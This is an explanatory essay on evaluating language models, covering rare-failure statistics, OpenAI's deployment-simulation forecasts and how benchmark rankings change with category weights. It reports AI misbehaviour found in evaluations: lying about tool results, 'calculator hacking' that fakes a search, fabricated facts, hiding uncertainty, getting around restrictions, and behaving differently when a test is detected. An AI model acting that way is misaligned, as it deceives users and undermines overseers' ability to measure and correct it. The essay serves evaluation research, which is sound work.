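A uniform sample of requests reveals little about rare failures. If a model never fails on n independent cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen about 2,500 times a day at ChatGPT's volume, but there is a 90 percent chance that it would not appear in a sample of 100,000.

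Evaluators can get more information from the same number of cases by testing more of the risky ones and reweighting the results. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests come from people in crisis, and a model gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of these cases and never otherwise. The true rate is 2 per 100,000 requests. A uniform sample of 10,000 requests includes about 10 from people in crisis and has an 82 percent chance of containing no dangerous advice. If the evaluator instead tests 5,000 crisis requests and 5,000 others, we would expect 100 failures. The raw failure rate would be 1 percent, but weighting the crisis requests by their true share, 0.001, gives an estimate of 2 per 100,000, with a standard error of 0.2 per 100,000.

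That standard error assumes that ordinary requests are safe. The test found no failures in 5,000 ordinary requests, but their true failure rate could still be 60 per 100,000, which is 30 times the estimated total. A single failure among them would add 20 per 100,000 to the estimate, because ordinary requests have almost all of the weight. Oversampling therefore works well only when the evaluator already knows which kinds of requests lead to the harm.

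The estimate also depends on the estimated share of risky requests, which even a small classification error can distort when those requests are rare. Suppose crisis requests make up 0.1 percent of the deployment log, and a classifier finds all of them but also mistakenly flags 0.2 percent of ordinary requests. The false positives outnumber the real crisis requests by two to one, so the estimated share of crisis requests rises to 0.3 percent and the estimated rate of dangerous advice triples.

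Errors of this kind multiply when an estimate has more factors. As an illustration of scale, Yu and colleagues estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations at roughly $10,000. They multiply the number of requests a year (3.65 million) by the share of relevant requests (1 percent), the model's failure rate (0.6 percent), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2 percent) and typical damages ($31,591). They had no figure for the share of requests that involve copyright, so they used the share that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award, but expected liability depends on the ordinary average, which the largest awards pull up. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average and the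 resulting liability are both about 13 times higher.

A single request can also produce rare failures, because a language model may answer it differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

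Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance weighting. They changed the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an altered model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original model gives it 0.01 percent of the time, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of brute-force sampling.

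Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They estimated that Phi-4, another of the models, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 percent. The failure rate on a benchmark's wordings may therefore be far from the rate on users' wordings, even if the benchmark covers exactly the right topics.

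They then accurately predicted the worst failures on new questions. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so nearly every "new" question was a rewording of one they had already tested. Real deployment would be much harder to predict. The method also requires access to a model's weights and depends on another model to recognise harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use similar statistics to forecast how risk grows as a model receives more requests. Their forecasts rely on past requests being representative of future ones, which they hope is true for many kinds of risk. They point out that searching for harmful prompts with an optimiser can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice and miss others that will.

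### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses past conversations instead of reweighting a test set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sample users' messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The proportion of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

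Every sampled message counts equally, so each kind of request appears about as often as it did in recent use, and nobody has to define cells or estimate their shares. But the target distribution is still the old model's traffic, so the forecast will be off if people use the new model differently.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent in each group of conventional evaluations. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort simulation results.

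The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. In one of these, calculator hacking, a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out temporary chats, use of its API and its coding agent Codex, and conversations from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and users who don't allow their data to be used to improve models. It also left out conversations with attached files, because its software couldn't process them. The results therefore mostly describe ordinary personal use of ChatGPT.

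The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For the earlier models, they made the forecasts retrospectively.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first tested how well the simulation predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

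Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the results were always tied, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the totals are 20 out of 27 for the simulation and 16 out of 27 for the challenging prompts. The simulation still did better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

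It is harder to forecast the rate itself. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
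| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which no one could have done from the old model's rate. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

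Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers had registered a prediction that it would do better than the no-change assumption. They stress that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that factor in each one.

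OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error is either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold both for the simulation and for simply assuming that rates stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but this mostly shows that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.87 whether the forecasts come from the simulation or from GPT-5.2's rates.

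Getting most categories right doesn't guarantee a correct total. If we add up the rates for the nine disallowed-content categories that also have challenging prompts, the simulation pointed to a fall of 6 percent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The actual sum rose by 22 percent. The simulation had the direction right in seven of the nine categories, but the other two, sexual content and harassment, accounted for more than 60 percent of the total. (A reply can count in more than one category, so these sums aren't exactly the share of replies with disallowed content.)

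The comparison with challenging prompts is also somewhat uncertain. Williams and colleagues converted the challenging-prompt results into forecast rates by fitting a line to data from earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected an error that made the challenging prompts look worse, but they did so after seeing the results, so they don't treat this result as confirmation of their prediction.

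All these comparisons use the same grader before and after release. If GPT-5 Thinking misses a kind of deception, it does so in both the simulated and the real conversations, so the forecast still looks accurate. The study tests whether the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, and only indirectly whether it predicts harm.

The researchers also searched the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. This search would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT data they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find rarer problems. According to OpenAI, the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

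### Where the errors came from

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the test environment than in the product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by having it replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies when the new model replays the old model's conversations, in 15 when it replays its own, and in 45 in actual use. The first two rates come from the same model and environment, so their ratio, 1.5, is the error from changed conversations. The last two come from the same model and kind of conversation, so their ratio, 3, is the error from the environment. The forecast of 10 is therefore too low by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. If the actual rate were 7.5, the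 change of environment would have halved the rate instead of tripling it, and the two errors would partly cancel.

In a weighted score, changed conversations mainly affect the weights, and a poor environment affects stability within cells. This match is imperfect because conversations with GPT-5.4 also include its own earlier replies, so they can change because of the model as well as its users.

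For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate the replies and the software in the real product, which they have since fixed. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

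Month-old traffic was a fairly good guide to new traffic, which is encouraging if the main worry is choosing the right population. But these releases were all similar chat products, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model that can do something quite new.

They also found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Updates to OpenAI's instructions for the models may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

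Realistic environments are particularly hard to create for agents, which may run hundreds of commands that depend on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model simulate the response to each command. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of online services.

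A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulator had none of this extra information. Guessing would give 50 percent. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the originals. This suggests that the environment was realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The simulation also produced a forecast for GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

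OpenAI has continued to use the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's safety report for that model, came from deployment simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, for example by getting around restrictions, though the card describes the absolute number of cases as low. Outsiders could check a forecast like this only if OpenAI published the rates it measured after release, because they don't have the conversations.

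### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset. They had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

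This is a good result given that the conversations were about two years old and came from people who had agreed to make them public. It is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies from one that occurs 100 times, but often not accurate enough to tell whether a new model is better or worse than the previous one.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this gap, because the average error for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. Larger errors in the agent categories still make sense,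 because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and few involve tools.

Neither study tested whether reweighting WildChat would help. An evaluator could use OpenAI's published usage figures to give more weight to topics that have become more common since 2024. This might reduce the error for ordinary chat, but WildChat has too few long sessions with tools for reweighting to help much with agents.

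Outside evaluators also usually can't see the reasoning a model produces before it replies. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, it is difficult to tell whether a model had doubts that it left out of its reply.

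Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging 10,000 replies from each. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly measure common faults, such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Since they had no deployment data for the other companies' models, the agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches behaviour in real use.

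### What weights can't repair

Even a test with the right mix of requests can fail to predict what happens when people use a system. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in which people used language models to identify a medical condition. The models named the right condition 95 percent of the time when doctors wrote the questions, but people who used the models named it 34 percent of the time, no better than people without a model.

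The researchers divided the gap of 61 percentage points into three parts by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| What was tested | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| One complete question written by a doctor | 95% | |
| One question written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| A conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's own conclusion afterwards | 34% | 30 points |

Reweighting could have corrected the first drop if the original test had included some questions written by patients. It had none, so the overlap condition failed, and the evaluators had to collect new questions before reweighting.

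The second drop comes from a different kind of interaction. In a conversation, patients can reveal their symptoms a little at a time, and the model has to decide what to ask next. An evaluator who has tested only single questions can give more weight to vague questions or common illnesses, but reweighting those results can't measure how well the model asks for missing information.

The largest drop occurred between the model's answer and the patient's decision. Patients may misunderstand a correct answer, or ignore it because they already have another explanation in mind. A test that scores only the model's answers can't detect this, however closely its questions match real ones. The size of the effect depends on what the trial measures. When the task was to choose a course of action, such as going to hospital or treating the problem at home, the models scored 56 percent alone and people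 using them scored 44 percent, a gap of only 12 points.

Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each part depends on the order in which they changed the test. If they had moved from single questions to conversations before replacing the doctors' questions, the first two drops might have differed from 12 and 19 points but would still have added up to 31. The split also comes from one trial, and the researchers don't expect the same numbers elsewhere.

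Whether people act on a reply also matters when the reply is harmful. OpenAI's forecasts estimate how often a model gives a reply that its grader labels unsafe, but most people who get bad medical advice may ignore it, while a few follow it and get hurt. If a new model gave bad advice half as often but sounded twice as convincing, the forecast would fall by half and the number of people hurt might not change.

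Raman and colleagues therefore recommend testing in stages. Evaluators first compare the benchmark's assumptions with the planned use, then collect real conversations to check the benchmark's questions and type of interaction against them. If the model still does well, they run a behavioural study or a randomised trial to find out what people do with its answers. This is slower and more expensive than reweighting, so evaluators have to decide which uses are risky enough to justify it.

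## How much do conclusions change when the weights change?

Two evaluators can study the same usage data and still choose weights that differ by ten percentage points or more. Before relying on a comparison between models, it is worth checking whether a difference that large would change the result. Suppose two models get these scores, in percent, on three kinds of request.

| Category | Weight | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
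|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.50 | 80 | 76 | +4 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 74 | 80 | −6 |
| Summaries | 0.30 | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 76.1 | 75.0 | +1.1 |

Model A leads by 1.1 points with these weights, but model B leads by 0.33 points if the three categories count equally. Each model is ahead in at least one category, so the same-weights result allows either to lead overall, and the change in leader isn't a Simpson's reversal.

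### How far do the weights have to move?

Moving weight from one category to another changes A's overall lead by the amount moved times the difference between its leads in the two categories. A's lead is 10 points larger in tutoring than in translation, so its overall lead shrinks by 0.1 points for each percentage point of weight moved from tutoring to translation. Its overall lead of 1.1 points disappears after a move of 1.1/10 = 0.11, which makes the weights 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30.

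This is also the smallest shift that reverses the result, since no other transfer reduces A's lead as much per percentage point. Reversing it by moving weight from summaries to translation would take 16 percentage points, and from tutoring to summaries would take 37. In general, the evaluator finds the smallest shift by moving weight from the category where the leader is furthest ahead to the one where it is furthest behind. If the first category runs out of weight before the models tie, the evaluator continues with the category where the leader has its next-largest lead.

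The smallest shift treats every percentage point of weight as equally easy to move, which is doubtful for rare categories. Translation could grow by 11 points, from 20 to 31 percent of requests, but the same increase would make a category with 1 percent of requests 12 times as common.

A category's break-even weight is the weight at which the models would tie if the other categories kept their proportions to each other. For translation it is 32 percent. For tutoring it is 31 percent, so A stays ahead until tutoring falls by 19 percentage points. Summaries have no break-even weight because A leads whether they make up none of the requests or all of them, so their share doesn't affect the choice of model. The calculation assumes that only one share is in doubt, so it can miss a reversal that requires two changes at once.

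### How many weightings does each model win?

An evaluator with no preferred weights could treat every possible set of weights as equally likely and calculate the share in which each model wins. With three categories, the possible sets form a triangle with a category at each corner. B wins in a smaller triangle at the translation corner. Along the side from translation to tutoring, B leads when translation has more than 40 percent of the weight, so the smaller triangle covers 60 percent of that side. It covers six sevenths of the side from translation to summaries. Its area is therefore 0.6 × 6/7 = 36/70 of the whole, which leaves A with 34/70, or 49 percent.

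That figure depends heavily on how the evaluator draws the categories. If the evaluator splits translation into two categories, from English and into English, and both models score the same on each as they did on the whole, A's share falls from 49 to 21 percent. The split raises translation's total weight from a third to a half on average, as it would with equal weights.

It makes more sense to count only weightings that someone could defend.

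| Weightings included | A leads in |
|---|---|
| Any weights that sum to 1 | 49% |
| Each weight within 20 percentage points of the baseline | 85% |
| Each weight within 10 percentage points of the baseline | 100% |

These percentages describe the chosen set of weightings, not the probability that A is the better model. An evaluator can raise or lower them by changing the set, so it is best to fix the set before looking at the scores.

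### The worst score within a stated distance

A cautious evaluator may want to know how low a model's score could be if the weights are somewhat wrong. Suppose up to 15 percentage points of weight could be misplaced. A's score is lowest when those 15 points move from tutoring, its best category, to summaries, its worst, which gives 76.1 − 0.15 × 9 = 74.75. B's score is lowest when they move from translation to summaries, which gives 75.0 − 0.15 × 10 = 73.50.

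A's worst score is 1.25 points better than B's, even though B would lead by 0.4 points if 15 percentage points of weight moved from tutoring to translation. This can happen because the two worst scores come from different weightings, and a deployment has only one. Worst scores suit someone who needs an assurance about a single model, such as a hospital that requires at least 70 percent. To compare two models, the evaluator should find A's smallest lead under any permitted weighting, which here is 1.1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.4.

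Someone also has to choose the distance, and past changes in the mix of requests are a reasonable guide. If the distance is large enough to allow all the weight to fall on any one category, the worst score is the model's score in its weakest category, and the baseline weights no longer matter. Changing the weights doesn't account for a drop in the category scores themselves, so the result also depends on stability within cells.

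### A tie is not a reversal

All four checks treat the category scores as exact. Suppose each category has 400 test cases, both models answer every case, and exactly one model is right on about 20 percent of them. The standard error of A's lead is then about 2.2 points in each category and 1.4 points overall.

| Weights | A's lead | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.1 | −1.6 to +3.8 |
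| Equal | −0.3 | −2.9 to +2.2 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither A nor B is clearly ahead under either set of weights. An evaluator can claim a reversal only if A is clearly ahead under one set of weights and B is clearly ahead under another. With these data, no set of weights puts A ahead by more than the margin of error. B is clearly ahead only under fairly extreme weights, for example when summaries have 30 percent, translation has at least 61 percent and tutoring has the rest.

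More test cases would help, but many might be needed. It would take about 2,400 cases per category to distinguish the baseline lead of 1.1 points from zero, and about 23,000 per category to do the same for B's lead of 0.33 points under equal weights.

A count of the weightings that favor A or B should therefore have three groups: A clearly ahead, B clearly ahead, and too close to call. Weightings that concentrate on a few cases have a smaller effective sample size, so they fall into the third group more often. An evaluator who searches hundreds of weightings for a clear winner also needs wider intervals, because some weightings will appear to show one by chance.

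### Rankings that changed

The BenchHub experiments in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared the accuracy of 15 models under four mixes of subjects: a random draw, a draw balanced by subject, and the mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena. The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy averaged 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and reached 4.95 and 7.25 points for individual models. The ranking also changed somewhat, because the shifts differed between models. When the researchers compared a model's ranks under two mixes, the difference was statistically significant in a little over half of the comparisons in both languages, though significance doesn't show how many places a model moved.

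Models with similar overall scores often differ more within individual categories. Among pairs of models whose overall English scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the gap within a typical subject was 4.70. Models A and B similarly have an overall gap of 1.1 points and an average category gap of 3.7.

In 29.5 percent of model pairs, one model scores higher on science and the other on art and sports. Each of these pairs has a break-even mix of the two subjects, at which the models' overall scores are equal. For the remaining pairs, no mix of just these two subjects changes which model leads. Some of the pairs that reverse order may be nearly tied in one subject or both.

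The researchers then chose questions to suit particular products. For an English legal chatbot, they combined legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers, and compared the ranking with one from a general test balanced by subject. The top two models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-30B, changed places, and Gemma 3 12B replaced Qwen3-32B in the top five. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same but Mistral Small moved into third place. The published comparison gives ranks without scores, so a buyer can't tell how far ahead the new top model for the legal chatbot is.

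In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) varied the weights at random for a much larger set of models, the 4,576 on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. Its parameter α controls how close to equal the weights are. At α = 1, every weighting is equally likely, as in the calculation that gave model A 49 percent. With six benchmarks, each weight averages 16.7 percent, and α determines its standard deviation.

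| α | Standard deviation of each weight (percentage points) | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
| 1 | 14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 63% |

Twenty-three models came first in at least one draw of the weights at α = 1. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, the set of competition problems.

Any claim that a ranking is fragile or robust needs to include the spread of the weights, because the figure ranges from 12 to 63 percent depending on that spread. At α = 0.1, one benchmark often gets most of the weight, so a new leader is not surprising. The 12 percent is more worrying because it comes from weights that most people would accept as roughly equal.

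A change in which model ranks first can still matter little. When thousands of models are ranked, many of them variants of the same few systems, the top few may have nearly equal scores, and the experiment doesn't measure how many points the old leader lost by. If the old leader is now second by 0.2 points, a buyer who picked it has lost very little.

Sha and Zhao found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. Removing a benchmark is also a weight change, because it sets that benchmark's weight to zero. When they removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with a sixth of the total weight, the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, though nine of the top ten stayed there.

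### Rankings that held

In medicine, *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a patient needs care, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The main test has 527 clear cases from five sources, half of them emergencies. When the researchers weighted the four levels of urgency equally, which cut the weight of emergencies to 25 percent, no model moved more than three places in the ranking. They also left out each source in turn, and in every version Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last.

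Leaving out a set of Reddit posts by patients, which supplies about a third of the cases, caused the largest change in rank, moving GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. The published accuracies by source imply that only about 3 percentage points separate third place from eighth on the remaining 347 cases. A single model's accuracy on that many cases has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

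Claude Opus 4.7 stays in first place without the Reddit posts, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from 6 points to about half a point, a difference of one or two cases. Ranks can make a small change in scores look large, as they do for GPT-5-mini, or hide a large one, so evaluators should also report the score gaps between models.

Absolute scores were less stable than ranks. Leaving out a source changed some scores by up to 13.5 points, and weighting the levels of urgency equally lowered every model's accuracy. A hospital could ignore these changes when choosing between models, but they could affect whether a model meets a regulator's requirement of, say, 80 percent accuracy.

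In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothing shop. The overall score gives 0.7 of the weight to growth in the shop's assets, 0.2 to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 0.1 to continuity (staying active until the end). The researchers also tried weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a score based on growth alone. Across the three scores, the only change in the ranking was that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place.

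Every model got full marks for continuity, so only business and reliability can separate them. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the same model is ahead on both, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. The remaining pair, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, is the one that changed places. Gemini is ahead by 0.042 on business and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.080 on reliability, so with continuity fixed at a weight of 0.1, they tie when business has a weight of 0.59.

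The paper's comparison of models with human experts is less stable. The experts scored 0.708, higher than every model, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. But DeepSeek did slightly better than the experts on business and worse on reliability, so it would lead if business had a weight above 0.77 instead of 0.70. The result depends even more on which human attempts are counted. The experts' score includes some retries, and counting only the earliest completed attempt in each setting lowers it to 0.656.

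The ranking is stable across the components, but it can change with the mix of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8, second overall, beats DeepSeek in four of the 11 scenarios: a failed supplier, a trade war, a sudden fall in demand, and several shocks at once. These four have 36 percent of the weight in the average, and Claude would lead if they had more than 58 percent. A shop that expects a turbulent year might think that weight reasonable.

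*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on configuring software to run reliably on new machines. Each of the 136 tasks has four layers of checks, which test whether the software builds, starts, behaves correctly and meets the specification. Replacing the original layer weights of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20 with equal weights did not change the overall order of the models. The main measure, the share of tasks that pass every layer, doesn't depend on these weights.

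It does depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both completed 95 of the 136.

| | New configurations (66 tasks) | Repairs (70 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 39 (59.1%) | 56 (80.0%) | 95 (69.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 (50.0%) | 62 (88.6%) | 95 (69.9%) |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-Terra tie at the benchmark's own mix of 48.5 percent new configurations. DeepSeek would rank higher for a company that mostly repairs existing systems, and GPT-5.6-Terra would rank higher for one that mostly builds new ones. Either ranking is based on six tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. Even the gap between the top two models overall, 75.0 against 72.8 percent, is well within chance variation (p = 0.59).

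### When to expect a stable result

Moving weight between categories can change A's overall lead over B by at most the amount of weight moved times the difference between A's largest and smallest category leads. That difference is 10 points, so a disagreement over where to put 5 percentage points of weight can change the lead by at most half a point. A comparison is stable when the overall lead is large relative to this maximum change.

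Rankings are most clearly stable under reweighting when one model leads nearly everywhere, as DeepSeek does on the components of StoreBench. If a model trails in only one minor category, and by a small margin, the weights would have to shift a lot for it to fall behind overall.

Moving weight between two categories also changes little when their scores are strongly correlated, because a model that leads in one tends to have a similar lead in the other. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, the rankings on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, have a correlation of 0.96.

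However, even when benchmarks correlate strongly across a whole leaderboard, the top ranks can still depend on the weights. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent scores the leaderboard's six benchmarks amount to, where 1 means that all six rank the models alike. The estimate is only 1.7 for all 4,576 models, yet the leader still changed in 38 percent of draws at α = 1. Most of the correlation comes from differences between weak and strong models, which any benchmark would show. Within groups of 500 models with similar overall scores, the estimate fell from 2.65 for the weakest group to 1.40 for fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that the best models differ more in what their developers trained them for.

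An evaluator choosing between a few leading models should therefore compare category leads among those models only, because a high correlation that includes hundreds of much weaker models is little help in making that choice.

### Measured weights and judged weights

The baseline weights for A and B could be shares of requests or judgments of importance, and the two need different checks. An evaluator can compare shares of requests with a deployment log. If the 50, 20 and 30 percent came from a random sample of 1,000 logged requests, translation's true share would probably be between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, well below its break-even weight of 32 percent. The uncertainty in all three shares would add a standard error of only 0.12 points to A's lead, compared with 1.4 from the test cases, so the evaluator would gain more precision by grading more answers than by sampling more of the log.

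Change over time is a more serious risk. According to Gizmodo, the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell by 20 percentage points in a year. A shift of that size from tutoring to translation would put B ahead by 0.9 points. The permitted distance for measured weights should therefore reflect past drift and errors in sorting requests, as well as sample size.

We can't use logs to show that an importance weight is wrong. Raghuvanshi and colleagues describe their weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as a judgment about what matters in running a shop. Data on lost customers could inform that judgment, but two owners with the same data could still disagree about how much profit to give up for better service. Random weights can be useful here if they cover the views people actually hold. If a result holds under all of those views, nobody has to settle the disagreement. Otherwise, people first have to decide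 who should set the weights.

Many published weights mix shares with importance, and keeping the two separate makes it easier to see where people disagree. Suppose everyone accepts the measured shares for tutoring, translation and summaries, but some people think translation errors do more harm because they end up in contracts and medical leaflets. If s is the harm of a translation error relative to an error in the other categories, A leads when 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 > 0.2 × 6 × s, which holds when s is below about 1.9. People who set s at 1.5 should therefore choose A, and those who set it at 3 should choose B, subject to the same sampling error as before.

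Some weights result from how a dataset was built, not from measurement or judgment. Linzmayer and colleagues say that their pooled accuracy describes the cases they released, not a deployment population. Emergencies make up half of the clear cases because of what the five sources contained, and they get 25 percent under equal weights because there are four levels of urgency. To set its own weights, a clinic would need to count its patients' questions at each level of urgency and decide how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily.
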